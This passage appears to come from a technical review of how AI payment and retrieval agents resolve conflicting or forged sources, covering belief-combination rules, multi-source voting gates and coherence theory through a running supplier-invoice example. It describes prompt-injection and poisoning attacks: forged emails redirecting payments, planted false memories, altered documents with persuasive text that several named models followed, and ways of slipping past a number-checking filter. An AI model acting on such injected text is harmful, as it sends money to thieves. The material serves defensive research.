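| Reference facts included in the answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6% | 81.7% | 84.9% |
| Unsupported or incorrect statements | Qwen3-4B | 51.4% | 36.9% | 33.3% |
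| Unsupported or incorrect statements | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 41.8% | 36.3% |

The first two rows come from LongFact and the others from RAGChecker, two benchmarks for answers based on documents. Even with ArbGraph, about a third of the statements on RAGChecker were unsupported or wrong.

Without the graph, Qwen3-4B's answers included only 66.1% of the reference facts. Replacing the repeated rounds with a single decision gave 72.2%, and forcing the model to decide every time gave 75.8%. Removing the first relevance filter also reduced the figure to 74.0%, so part of the gain comes from leaving out irrelevant material.

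Niu and colleagues used documents from Wikipedia and planted no forgeries. The deciding model was right in 48 of the 50 cases they checked, but those cases involved ordinary errors and ambiguity. For Harrow, the model would receive the wording of the email and the website but no information that one login controls both. Merging identical claims removes some repetition, but it can't replace a count of control domains.

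### How strong conflict can become false certainty

Some systems combine sources with a formula and require the results to add up to 100%. Dempster's rule, which Arthur Dempster published in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed into a general theory of evidence in 1976, is the best-known example. It multiplies the two sources' degrees of belief, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and scales up what is left:

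m(A) = m₁(A) × m₂(A) / (1 − K)

Here A is one possible answer, m₁ and m₂ are the beliefs the two sources assign to it, and K is the total share of contradictory combinations. The full rule also covers beliefs spread over several possible answers.

In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh showed how badly this can go wrong. His example was two doctors who disagreed about a diagnosis, but the same problem arises with accounts. Suppose Harrow had an old account, 4410. One source assigns a belief of 0.99 to 2207 and 0.01 to 4410, while the other assigns 0.99 to 9915 and 0.01 to 4410.

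| | Second source: 9915 (0.99) | Second source: 4410 (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **First source: 2207 (0.99)** | 0.9801, contradictory | 0.0099, contradictory |
| **First source: 4410 (0.01)** | 0.0099, contradictory | 0.0001, in agreement |

The contradictory combinations add up to K = 0.9999. The remaining 0.0001 is all for 4410, so the belief in 4410 becomes 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 1, even though both sources gave that account a very low belief. The result would still be 1 if each source had given 4410 a belief of one in a million.

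Defenders of the rule reply that the answer follows from the inputs. The first source rules out 9915 and the second rules out 2207, so if both are completely reliable, 4410 is the only account left. But two sources that disagree this strongly are unlikely to both be completely reliable, and the result changes drastically if the program allows for a little error.

| Method | 2207 | 9915 | 4410 | Unknown |
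|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule with the original beliefs | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each source moves 0.1 points from its favourite to the other's | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Each source keeps back 10% of its belief as "don't know" | 46.9% | 46.9% | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Contradictory share counts as "unknown" | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% |

The last row uses a variant that Ronald Yager proposed in 1987. It fits a payment agent well, because an agent that is 99.99% unsure should make no payment. Designers who keep Dempster's rule can get similar protection by checking K before scaling up the result. A K close to 1 means the sources almost completely disagree, which the scaled result doesn't show.

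Multiplying ordinary probabilities has the same problem when sources assign a probability of zero. ArbGraph avoids it because the scores of competing claims don't have to add up to 1, so two claims can both remain credible or both lose credibility.

### Passing the disagreement on

A memory system can also leave conflicts between claims unresolved. Khan and colleagues tested this with three agents that debate a question for two rounds before a judge gives the answer. When claims in the agents' shared memory conflict, a single setting determines whether the agents receive only the top-ranked claim or every competing claim in ranked order. If they receive every claim, each one comes with its writer, its trust score, the amount of evidence for it, and whether a later claim has replaced it.

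The researchers planted a false claim for each of 122 questions about long conversations. Each false claim gave the same type of answer as the true one, such as a different person's name, and was dated 30 days later. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the agents received | F1 | Answers that gave the planted lie |
|---|---|---|
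| Top-ranked claim only | 0.116 | 22 of 122 |
| All competing claims | 0.456 | 7 of 122 |

The change raised token use only slightly, from about 11,300 tokens (short pieces of text) per question to 11,600. But the size of the effect depends on a setting that the researchers changed after their first run. They had planned to limit the memory search to 40 stored links per question. At that limit, the search found the planted contradiction for only 12 of 51 questions, and passing on all claims improved F1 on those 51 by just 0.084. After they raised the limit to 200, it found 40 of 51. The result at 200 is a fairer test of what happens once a conflict reaches the agents, while the result at 40 shows how often an ordinary search can miss it.

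The comparison also favours the full set in two ways. The ranking puts recent claims first, and every lie was more recent than the truth, so the top-ranked claim was often bound to be wrong. A ranking based on authority might have done much better. Each lie also competed with the correct answer, so agents given both claims always saw the correct answer, which would help even if they were poor at judging sources.

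All the results come from one model, gpt-oss-120b. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the gain was 0.032 and could have been due to chance. The gain was 0.111 on the 33 of 100 questions where the agents received a conflict. On the conversation questions, giving the agents the entire conversation was more accurate than any memory search, though it used about 13 times as many tokens.

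The same experiment included a filter designed to reject lies before they entered memory. The filter gave higher scores to claims about people and things already in memory. Every planted value was already there, compared with 53% of the correct ones, so the filter often scored the lies higher. It rejected 3 of 122 lies, but marked an existing claim as replaced 123 times. With the higher search limit, turning the filter on reduced F1 by 0.075.

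LatticeMind's results seem to support the opposite conclusion. On ConflictBank, combining several agents' findings without settling their conflicts gave 32% accuracy and a debate gave 45%, compared with LatticeMind's 97%. The tasks and models differ, so neither study refutes the other. In both, though, the successful method had a model compare the competing claims together with information about their evidence. The weak methods either removed one claim beforehand or merged the findings without comparing them.

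### Matching the method to the cost of a mistake

None of these five studies varies how much a wrong decision costs, so they can't show which method suits which decision. A simple comparison of costs gives some guidance. An agent should ask someone when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that its choice is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose a telephone call to Harrow takes €10 of staff time.

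| Decision | Loss if wrong | Call if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Put a delivery date in the calendar | €20 | 50% |
| Pay a €40,000 invoice to a new account | €40,000 | 0.025% |

A quick rule such as "take the latest message" is good enough for the delivery date. The agent can correct the calendar when another message arrives, and a call would usually be more trouble than the mistake. Recency is also a sensible guide here, because suppliers often change delivery dates and a thief gains little by forging one.

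When a person will read the answer, the agent can report the disagreement. It could write, "Our vendor record gives 2207, confirmed by telephone. An email from 5 October gives 9915, and nobody has confirmed it." LEDGER would have to change to support this, because it never shows disputed claims to the agent. A manager who asked for Harrow's account would get 2207 with no sign that anyone had claimed otherwise. The software, rather than the model, should also add the disagreement to the answer, since models often leave it out.

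Showing an agent both claims isn't enough for the payment. In the debate experiment, agents that saw all the competing claims still answered with the planted lie in 7 of 122 cases (5.7%). That rate covers only questions with a planted lie, so it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary payment would go wrong. But if even one change of account in 200 is a forgery and the agents accept 5.7% of forgeries, the chance of paying a thief is about 0.029%, above the 0.025% limit.

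The payment software should therefore stop when a conflict is unresolved. It could read LEDGER's disputed entries directly and hold any payment whose account has one, regardless of how the conflicting sources rank. This lets anyone who can email the buyer delay payments, because even an obvious forgery creates a dispute. Spending €10 on a telephone call to rule out forgery is reasonable for a €40,000 invoice, but a buyer that receives hundreds of false notices a day would first need to filter out senders with no connection to the supplier.

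## Acting only when enough independent sources agree

Payment software that stops at every unresolved conflict also needs a rule for when it may go ahead. Pandey and colleagues propose a gate between the agent and the payment system. A language model reads each source separately and reports the payee, account and amount it finds. A program with fixed rules then decides each field, and the payment goes ahead only if every field passes. Otherwise the program abstains and a person takes over.

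### What the program fixes before reading the evidence

The program turns the user's instruction into a fixed outline of the payment before it opens any email or web page. Documents can supply the values the outline leaves open, but they can't change the outline.

| Part of the outline | Harrow example |
|---|---|
| Operation | Pay a supplier's invoice |
| Transaction | Invoice H-118 |
| Facts the evidence must establish | Who the payee is, and that the invoice matches an order |
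| Eligible sources | Vendor record, Harrow's login, the bank |
| Allowed destinations | Accounts of approved suppliers |
| Amount cap | €40,800 (an order for €40,000 plus 2%) |
| Policy version | The buyer's rules as of 5 October |

The outline stops an attack that checking the fields would miss. Suppose a forged email steers the agent towards invoice H-131, a genuine Harrow invoice that the buyer has already paid. The sources agree on its payee, account and amount, so without the outline every field would pass and the buyer would pay twice. The program rejects the payment because the outline names H-118.

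Someone could also change a payment after the program approves it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies approvals that each cover one exact payment and work only once. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous requests to use the same approval succeeded. The specification also labels each required piece of evidence as valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict, and only valid evidence counts towards approval.

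### Two guarantees

Let k be the largest number of control domains the buyer thinks an attacker could control at once. Pandey and colleagues distinguish two guarantees a gate could give against any attack within that limit. Exact-value tolerance means the gate always returns the correct value, while safety with abstention means it returns either the correct value or nothing.

Suppose a thief controls Harrow's login and 2207 is still the right account. A gate with the first guarantee still pays 2207, but one with only the second may hold the payment, so the thief can delay the money but can't steal it.

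To protect against one compromised domain, the second guarantee requires evidence from two domains, while the first requires three. But a gate that never pays anyone also satisfies the second guarantee, so a low rate of wrong payments means little without the number of correct ones.

### Why exactly one payment must fit the evidence

A payment is feasible if it fits the outline and if at most k compromised domains could explain all the evidence against it. The central theorem is that a gate that must never make a wrong payment may act only when exactly one payment is feasible.

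The proof compares two situations in which payments to 2207 and 9915 are both feasible. In one, 2207 is correct and an attacker has falsified the evidence for 9915. In the other, 9915 is correct and an attacker has falsified the evidence for 2207. Both situations produce the same documents, so an agent that has only the documents must do the same thing in both. Whichever account it pays, it will be wrong in one of them, so it has to abstain.

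Now suppose only the payment to 2207 is feasible. The correct payment is always feasible, because the attacker controls at most k domains and everything that contradicts the correct payment comes from those domains. The payment to 2207 must therefore be the correct one, and the gate can make it safely.

This rule also abstains as little as the guarantee allows, because any gate that acted when two payments were feasible would make the wrong payment in one of the two situations.

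### The threshold rule applied to Harrow

When several control domains give a value for the same field, the gate can apply the theorem by counting votes. Each domain has one vote, no matter how many documents come from it. With N domains, a value qualifies if at most k of them disagree with it, which means it has at least N − k votes. The gate accepts a value only if no other value qualifies.

| Evidence, with k = 1 | Votes needed | Votes for 2207 | Votes for 9915 | Result |
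|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor record and Harrow's login | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both qualify, so the agent abstains |
| The same, plus a bank check that gives 2207 | 2 | 2 | 1 | The agent pays 2207 |
| The same, plus a bank check that gives 9915 | 2 | 1 | 2 | The agent pays 9915 |

The last row is the right result if Harrow has changed banks. The vendor record is then out of date, and the rule treats it like a compromised domain because it assumes that every uncompromised domain gives the true value. An honest mistake therefore counts toward the limit k. If the thief has instead stolen the login and deceived the bank, two domains are wrong, the guarantee for k = 1 no longer applies, and the agent pays the thief.

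In the worst case, all k compromised domains support the same false value, giving it k votes. This is below the threshold of N − k when N > 2k. The true value always has at least N − k votes, so it is then the only value that qualifies. The gate can therefore guarantee the correct value against one compromised domain out of three, two out of five, or three out of seven.

Pandey and colleagues checked this boundary by simulating 4,000 attacks for each combination of up to three compromised domains and up to eight domains in total. The gate never accepted a wrong value as long as one domain was honest, and it always accepted the right one when N exceeded 2k.

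### Rules for other fields

The account illustrates the arithmetic, but the actual gate doesn't decide accounts by vote, because often only one source states them. The gate has four rules for different kinds of field.

| Rule | Where it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Identities that several sources state | Every required domain gives the same value |
| Threshold | Values that several sources state | Exactly one value has N − k votes |
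| Reconciliation | The invoiced amount | The amount is within the authorised cap |
| Anchor | The payee's account | The account matches the payee's name at the bank and is on the buyer's list |

Requiring unanimity is the safest voting rule because a false value passes only if every domain is compromised. It is also the easiest to block, since a single domain can stop the payment by disagreeing.

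Reconciliation limits the size of a loss but doesn't establish the correct amount. If Harrow's order was for €40,000 and the cap is €40,800, a thief could raise the invoice to €40,700 and it would still pass.

The anchor rule is needed because any single source might have been compromised. The program would hold a payment to account 9915 even if the bank confirmed that Harrow owned it, because the account isn't on the buyer's list. If Harrow really does change banks, someone at the buyer has to update the list before the agent can pay.

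### What happens when a part is missing

Pandey and colleagues tested whether the gate needs all its parts by removing them one at a time in a simulation without a language model. The attacker controlled one domain.

| Part removed | Attack that then succeeded every time | Harrow example |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction key | Using an amount from another transaction | An amount approved for H-131 counts towards H-118 |
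| List of approved accounts | A thief's account with a matching name | A thief opens an account in Harrow's name |
| Mandatory sources | Leaving out a source | The vendor record is missing and the email decides alone |
| One vote per domain | Adding copies | Forwarded copies of the email count as extra votes |
| Authentication | Inventing sources | A thief creates three new "banks" that confirm 9915 |

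Removing any one of the gate's five parts let in only the attack matched to that part, and the complete gate stopped all five attacks. This shows that each part does a separate job, but not that the five parts cover every possible attack.

### The test with five models

The next test added five live models, each of which processed 80 payments with five documents per payment. In 54 of the payments, the researchers altered one document to change the payee, redirect the money or change the amount, and added text to persuade the model. For the gate, the model read each document in a separate call. For comparison, it also read all five together, and an agent without a gate paid whatever the model proposed.

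| Model | Wrong payments without the gate | Wrong payments with the gate | Honest payments the gate held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the models read the altered document alone, Claude Opus 4.8 never followed it and the other four always did. Under attack, the gate abstained in at most 6% of cases and otherwise paid correctly. The 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 is one payment out of 26. Each model faced 54 attacks, so an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.5%.

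Much of this result follows from the voting rule. One altered document out of five can't win a vote that requires four, so the gate could make a wrong payment only if the model also misread several unaltered documents. The test therefore mainly measures how reliably the models copy values from unaltered documents.

The researchers also ran the test with three documents and the unanimity rule. The gate again made no wrong payments, but it held as many as 12% of honest ones, because a single misreading breaks unanimity. Without the gate, GPT-5.5 proposed the attacker's value in 85% of attacks with three documents and 72% with five, so the extra honest documents helped only a little.

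A separate run compared the gate with other defences, again with 80 payments per model, 44 of them under attack. One defence follows the logic of two published systems, CaMeL and FIDES, and blocks any payment whose decisive details come only from untrusted documents. Another follows a system called PCAS and checks payments against an amount cap and a list of known suppliers and accounts. The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 45% and the last column are calculated from the other figures.

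| Defence | Wrong payments under attack | Correct payments, out of all 80 | Payments held |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | At most 45% | None |
| Refuse details from untrusted documents | 0% | 0% | All |
| Check the list and the cap | 18% | 29% | More than half |
| Multi-source gate | 0% | 98% | About 2% |

Across the five models, the gate paid correctly in 96% to 100% of cases. It also paid every new supplier, while the list check paid none. That advantage disappears if the buyer applies the gate's anchor rule to accounts, because a new supplier's account isn't on the list either.

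The comparison also favours the gate because the researchers rebuilt the rival defences' rules instead of running the complete systems, and because the payments had several sources for each fact. In AgentDojo, the public test that *MemLineage* used, each fact has only one source, so Pandey and colleagues expect their gate to abstain throughout.

A final simulation gave an attacker full control of one source and let it add copies and revise its attempt after each refusal. The attacker never obtained a wrong payment in 2,000 cases. But the gate completed the correct payment only when the attacker substituted a different vendor. The gate abstained when the attacker used a new account, borrowed another vendor's account, inflated the amount, changed the currency or replaced the whole invoice. An attacker with one source may therefore be able to block payments even when it can't redirect them.

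### One model reads every source

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- An attacker can't impersonate a domain it doesn't control.
- An attacker can't alter the anchors, such as the list of approved accounts.
- Each piece of evidence belongs to the right transaction.
- The model reads honest documents correctly.

The last assumption is the hardest to justify, because the same model reads every source. Reading the documents in separate calls keeps a malicious instruction in one from affecting the others, but it doesn't prevent an error the model makes every time, such as misreading 2207 as 2270.

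Pandey and colleagues looked for such errors in 150 further payments with five documents each. They tested each of the five models alone and a mixed panel that used a different model for each document. Each of the six arrangements produced 654 readings of honest documents. None of these readings contained the attacker's value, and no two honest documents in the same payment yielded the same wrong value. The gate would have paid wrongly under attack only if three honest documents had agreed with the altered one.

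In the test, some models misspelled one supplier's name by converting its Cyrillic letters to Latin ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did this consistently, so its readings still matched despite the error. Claude Haiku 4.5 did it only sometimes, so its readings differed and the gate abstained in 4% of cases.

Using several models may not solve the buyer's problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large collections of test questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection and 60% on the other. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

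Voting may then be worse than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found the same problem in groups of three models answering medical questions, where many of a group's high-risk errors were unanimous.

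Those questions test knowledge and judgement, and copying an account number from a document is much easier, so the rates probably overstate the risk for a payment agent. They still show that three models reading one email shouldn't count as three independent readers, let alone three sources. A pattern-matching program seems a safer second reader for account numbers, since its errors are likely to differ from a language model's.

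### Agreement among documents from one publisher

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) uses pattern matching to detect altered figures in government documents. Filters that compare the overall meaning of passages miss such changes. When Patil changed a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500, the two versions still had a similarity score of 0.9998, where 1 means identical.

RAGShield extracts each figure together with what it describes, such as the standard deduction for a single filer. It then calculates the share of other passages that give the same figure:

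agreement = other passages with the same figure / all other passages on that subject

When there are at least two other passages to compare, the system labels a figure "verified" if agreement is above 80%, "suspicious" if it is zero, and "disputed" in between. A figure is also suspicious if the only other passage disagrees with it. The system replaces a disputed or suspicious passage with one that contains the most widely supported figure.

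Patil made 430 altered passages from five publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. RAGShield caught all of them, while a filter based on similarity missed 81.6%. But the attacks used only the 86 of 199 subjects that appeared in at least two passages. The result does not cover the other 113, which had no second passage for comparison.

All five publications also come from one agency, the IRS. RAGShield treats publication channels as independent even when they repeat one agency's decision. Someone with access to the IRS's publishing system could change every copy, so counting by control domain would give the passages a single vote. RAGShield's check works against an insider who alters one document but not the others.

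This rule would give the wrong warning if it were applied to the five Harrow inputs with equal trust. Three of the four other inputs agree with the email's account, so its agreement is 75% and the rule would label the email only disputed. No other input agrees with the vendor record, so the rule would label the record suspicious, and the system would replace it with a passage that gives 9915.

An attacker who knew how RAGShield's number reader worked got past it in 43 of 139 attempts by writing numbers in words, as "$15.5K", or as a percentage of last year's figure. Whenever the reader found the number, the comparison caught the change. Patil also reports no false alarms on 100 ordinary passages, but those contained no government figures, so the test doesn't show how often RAGShield would flag a correct figure.

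### Multiplying the error rates of several checks

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) expresses the value of agreement as a probability. Its gate checks a web page's contents before an agent acts on them, using three readers: one for the page's code, one for the text in a screenshot, and one for the accessibility tree, a description of the page for screen readers. To accept that content comes from a trusted source, the gate needs at least one report that it does and none that it doesn't.

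If the readers fail independently, the chance that they all accept a false claim is at most the product of their error rates:

e(all) ≤ e₁ × e₂ × … × eₘ

For example, if two independent readers accept 10% and 20% of false claims, only 2% of false claims should get past both. The paper assumes that every pair of readers is independent. That is enough to multiply the error rates of two readers, but with three, the third reader's error rate must also stay the same when the other two have failed.

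The product is too low when one attacker can prepare all the inputs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a thief controls Harrow's website, and that this control lets the thief deceive all three readers. The chance that all three fail is then 10%, whereas the product is 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't apply if an attacker controls the code, the screenshot, the accessibility tree and the record of where the page came from.

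In a test with 200 tasks, the complete gate allowed none of 140 unsafe actions. When it consulted only one reader, 40% of the attacks that relied on a false belief got through. In another test, a joint attack on two readers without their protections succeeded in all 100 cases. Each of those readers also failed every time by itself, so the test shows that adding a second broken reader doesn't help, but it doesn't measure how much a shared attacker adds to the risk.

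The three readers can't add a vote for 9915 by reading Harrow's website, however reliable they are, because the website is in the same control domain as the email.

### Does such a gate abstain too often?

Strict checking can make an agent useless. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a pilot in which five models diagnosed faults in computer infrastructure and proposed repairs. A strict checker blocked every unsafe action in 40 cases, but also all 19 needed repairs. It rejected 140 of the 284 arguments the models submitted, and the system never ran a diagnostic check to gather more evidence.

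Payments could run into the same difficulty, since three quarters of the sanctioned entities in the survey of real evidence depended on a single domain. Pandey and colleagues reply that, by the theorem, two payments fit the evidence whenever their ideal gate abstains, so any gate that acted then would sometimes pay wrongly. They say that the complaint does not hold "without enlarging k", but the wording seems reversed, because a larger k lets more payments fit the evidence and makes a tie more likely.

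Lowering k can allow some payments. If the bank check gives 2207 and the buyer sets k = 2 for fear of two compromised domains, both accounts qualify and the agent abstains. With k = 1 it pays 2207, but the evidence is the same and the buyer has accepted a weaker guarantee. Without the bank check, no value of k helps. Each account has one domain against it, so both qualify with k = 1 and neither does with k = 0.

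The theorem suits a buyer that must never pay wrongly when at most k domains are compromised, but many decisions don't need that guarantee. The rule treats every compromise of up to k domains as equally serious, even if one is far more likely than another. For a €20 purchase, a buyer could reasonably estimate how likely each compromise is and accept a small risk.

The gate the researchers built can also abstain more often than the theorem requires, because it decides each field separately. Suppose k = 1. The buyer's system gives account 2207 and an amount of €40,000. Harrow's login gives account 9915 but no amount, and the warehouse gives €45,000 but no account. Each field is tied, so the gate abstains. But if only one domain is bad, it must be the buyer's system, which disagrees with both of the others. The theorem's rule would therefore pay €45,000 to account 9915. Few buyers would want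 software to send money on that reasoning, so the extra caution may be welcome.

He and Yu offer a more practical remedy. If a database's main server stops responding, it may have crashed, or it may still be running behind a broken network connection. Starting a replacement is right if the server has crashed, but if it is still running, both servers will accept conflicting changes. Their system keeps every explanation that the evidence hasn't ruled out and acts only if the action is safe under all of them. Otherwise it runs a read-only check, such as contacting the server through a separate management connection, or passes the case to a person. The researchers labelled all the test cases themselves, so it is still unclear how often such checks would allow a blocked repair to go ahead in practice.

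The Harrow agent could likewise do anything that is safe under both explanations, such as acknowledging the invoice and setting the money aside. Before paying, it needs a check from a third domain, such as the bank. Whichever account that check confirms would then have two votes out of three.

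## When a single source is false but fully consistent with itself

Suppose instead that Harrow is a new supplier. The buyer has no vendor record for it and has never phoned the company. Harrow has sent an email, an invoice for €40,000 and a supplier registration form, and its website has a page of payment details. All four give account 9915, and anyone with Harrow's administrator login could have written all four.

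A source is self-consistent if its statements all agree with one another, whether or not they are true. Both an honest supplier with tidy records and a thief who has changed the account number everywhere meet this definition.

### Why every check passes

The table follows the four documents through the agent's checks, on the assumption that a thief wrote them and 9915 is false.

| Check | What the software finds | Result |
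|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Four signed entries in an intact chain | Pass |
| Reliability figure | No confirmed or refuted claims | Nothing to compare |
| Speaker binding | The documents come from Harrow's own domain | Pass |
| Subject binding | All four name Harrow and the right order | Pass |
| Standing | Harrow is speaking about its own account | Pass |
| Support graph | One claim, four supporting entries, no contradiction | One control domain |
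| Conflict rule | Only one account number | Nothing to compare |

Harrow's reliability figure for bank details is still the starting 0.50 because none of the bank details it has supplied have been confirmed or refuted. The figure reflects a lack of information, not an even chance of fraud. Correct delivery dates from Harrow wouldn't change it, and an honest new supplier would have the same figure.

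Only the count of control domains shows that something is missing. The count is 1, so someone with a single stolen login could have produced all the evidence. Honest new suppliers also have a count of 1 if their details come only from their own systems, so the count is no evidence that 9915 is false.

More documents of the same kind wouldn't help. Nechepurenko's point about copied fingerprints also applies to any set of records that a program derives from one file. The records show only that they are consistent with that file. Harrow's equivalent of the file is the number someone last typed into its payment settings.

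### What agreement can rule out

Agreement is still worth something, and a small calculation shows how much. Suppose the buyer considers three possibilities for a new supplier:

- The source is accurate and gives its true account in every document.
- The source is careless and makes mistakes separately in each document, so all four agree only 10% of the time.
- The source is compromised, and a thief has put the same false number in every document.

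Bayes' theorem multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing four matching statements, then divides by the total. All the figures are invented.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance that all four agree | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.90 | 1 | 0.900 | 97.0% |
| Careless | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.9% |
| Compromised | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 | 2.2% |
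| Total | 1 | | 0.928 | 100% |

Agreement nearly rules out carelessness, so the buyer's confidence that the source is accurate rises from 90% to 97%. The probability that the source is compromised also rises slightly, from 2% to about 2.2%, because the probability removed from carelessness is divided between the other two possibilities.

An accurate source and a compromised one would both certainly produce matching documents, so the accurate source is still 45 times as likely after the comparison as the compromised one, just as it was before. If eight documents agreed, and a careless source would produce such agreement only 1% of the time, the probability of carelessness would fall below 0.1%, while the probability of compromise would stay at 2.2%. A consistency check can therefore detect random error but not planned falsehood.

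The result depends on the three agreement figures, and a buyer could reasonably doubt each of them.

| Change to the assumptions | Accurate | Careless | Compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| A careless source copies one mistyped number into all four documents | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| The thief overlooks at least one document half the time | 98.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| An accurate source has an out-of-date document one time in five | 96.3% | 1.1% | 2.7% |

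The second row is the most troubling, because companies often fill in invoices, forms and web pages from one stored record. A single typing error appears in all of them, so agreement between them isn't even evidence against carelessness. The third row shows that comparing documents can catch a sloppy thief. In the last row, perfect agreement counts slightly against the source, because real companies tend to leave an outdated page somewhere.

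### A one-person election website

A careless source can spread its errors without any attacker. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses a Washington Post report of 30 October 2026 about The Ballot Brief, an obscure website run by one person that had become an important source for chatbots answering questions about the American midterm elections. The Post found errors on the site that had also appeared in chatbot answers. According to Chua, neither this site nor the others the Post identified had any malicious intent.

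Chua attributes the site's influence to its format. The sites the Post identified provided citations and had a structure that suited language models, and the chatbots favoured that structure over reliability. ChatGPT cited the site far less often after the Post raised the issue. Microsoft's Copilot cited it less after the story ran, while Anthropic's chatbot cited it more. At least the drop in ChatGPT's citations came after journalists had compared the site's statements with information from outside it.

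Several chatbots that rely on one site could easily mislead a voter who compares them. If they all give the same wrong registration deadline, the voter still has only one source for it. This is the single-template error again, with the copies spread across different companies' products.

Chatbots make election errors often enough to matter, though the overall error rate doesn't show how many come from one site. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a study of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and errors in 5.9% could have misled a voter. Claude, for example, gave Michigan deadlines for online and mail registration that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been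 inactive because the researchers used a programming interface for part of the study. The nonprofit said a separate comparison with the web version gave similar results.

Chua proposes that an agent follow a written procedure before relying on a site, checking when the site began, how many people run it, what their credentials are, how it corrects errors and who links to it. This would have flagged a site with a staff of one, and people could audit the agent's reasons afterwards. The procedure is more useful against carelessness than against compromise, because an attacker who takes over a respected site also takes over its age, staff list and links. Chua also expects propagandists to adapt to any such system. Chua's hostile example is the Pravda network, a group of sites that published millions of stories designed for language models to absorb.

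### When agreeing witnesses are evidence of truth

According to coherentists, a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two standard objections. First, coherence is internal to a set of beliefs, so it is unclear why it should reveal anything about the outside world. Second, for any coherent set, there could be an equally coherent set that contradicts it. For example, a thief could just as easily have written four matching documents for account 6140.

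C. I. Lewis gave the classic defence of agreement as evidence in 1946, using the example of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". A witness who invents a story has many to choose from, so separate inventions will rarely match, and when independent accounts do match, the best explanation is that they are true.

An invented example shows how strong this argument can be. Two trade directories each list a four-digit account number for Harrow. Each directory is right only 30% of the time, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 9,999 numbers. One directory alone gives 30% confidence in the number it lists. If both work independently and agree, confidence rises to 99.9%.

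If there is also a 2% chance that one thief controls both directories and has put the same false number in each, the same agreement gives only about 81% confidence. Directories of this quality agree on the true number just 9% of the time when no thief controls them, but they always match when one does, so even a small chance of shared control accounts for a large share of the matches.

Lewis also required each witness to have some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses was sufficient by itself. Michael Huemer in 1997, and Erik Olsson more generally in 2002, showed that standard probability theory supports Lewis. A report that leaves the probability of a claim unchanged must be equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Ratios for independent reports multiply, and 1 × 1 × 1 is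 still 1, so any number of such reports together also leaves the probability unchanged.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, give a formula that covers both good and bad witnesses. When n independent, equally reliable sources all report the same claim, its probability becomes:

P = a / (a + (1 − a)xⁿ)

Here a is the claim's probability before any reports, and x is the chance that a source reports the claim if the claim is false, divided by the chance that the source reports it if the claim is true. The table assumes even odds at the start and four matching reports.

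| Kind of source | x | Probability after four matching reports |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat reliable | 0.5 | 94% |
| Random | 1 | 50% |
| Worse than random | 2 | 6% |

The formula assumes independent reports. If one person wrote all four of Harrow's documents, n is 1, and the result for a somewhat reliable source is 67% instead of 94%.

### What the impossibility proofs leave open

Even with independent and partly reliable witnesses, a more coherent set of statements isn't always more likely to be true. In 2003 Bovens and Hartmann proved this by finding two sets of three statements where the reliability of the witnesses determines which set is more likely to be true. The same effect appears in this invented pair, which uses the general form of their earlier formula.

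| Before any reports, the chance that | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three statements are true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one is false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two are false | 0% | 70% |
| All three are false | 65% | 5% |
| **After three independent reports, the chance that all are true** | | |
| With fairly reliable witnesses (x = 0.1) | 62% | 65% |
| With less reliable witnesses (x = 0.5) | 18% | 15% |

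Set B is more likely to be true when the witnesses are good, and Set A when they are poor. A coherence measure that depends only on the statements has to rank the sets the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Olsson reached a similar conclusion in 2005 from an even simpler case, in which two witnesses say exactly the same thing and their agreement can change how reliable they seem. For any coherence measure that depends on the probabilities at all, he could construct a case where greater coherence went with a lower probability of truth. Olsson also wrote the encyclopedia entry, so its account of the dispute comes from one of the participants.

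These proofs show why a program shouldn't turn how well statements fit together into a score for truth, even when the sources are independent. They don't explain what goes wrong with Harrow, because they assume independent witnesses and Harrow's documents may all have one author.

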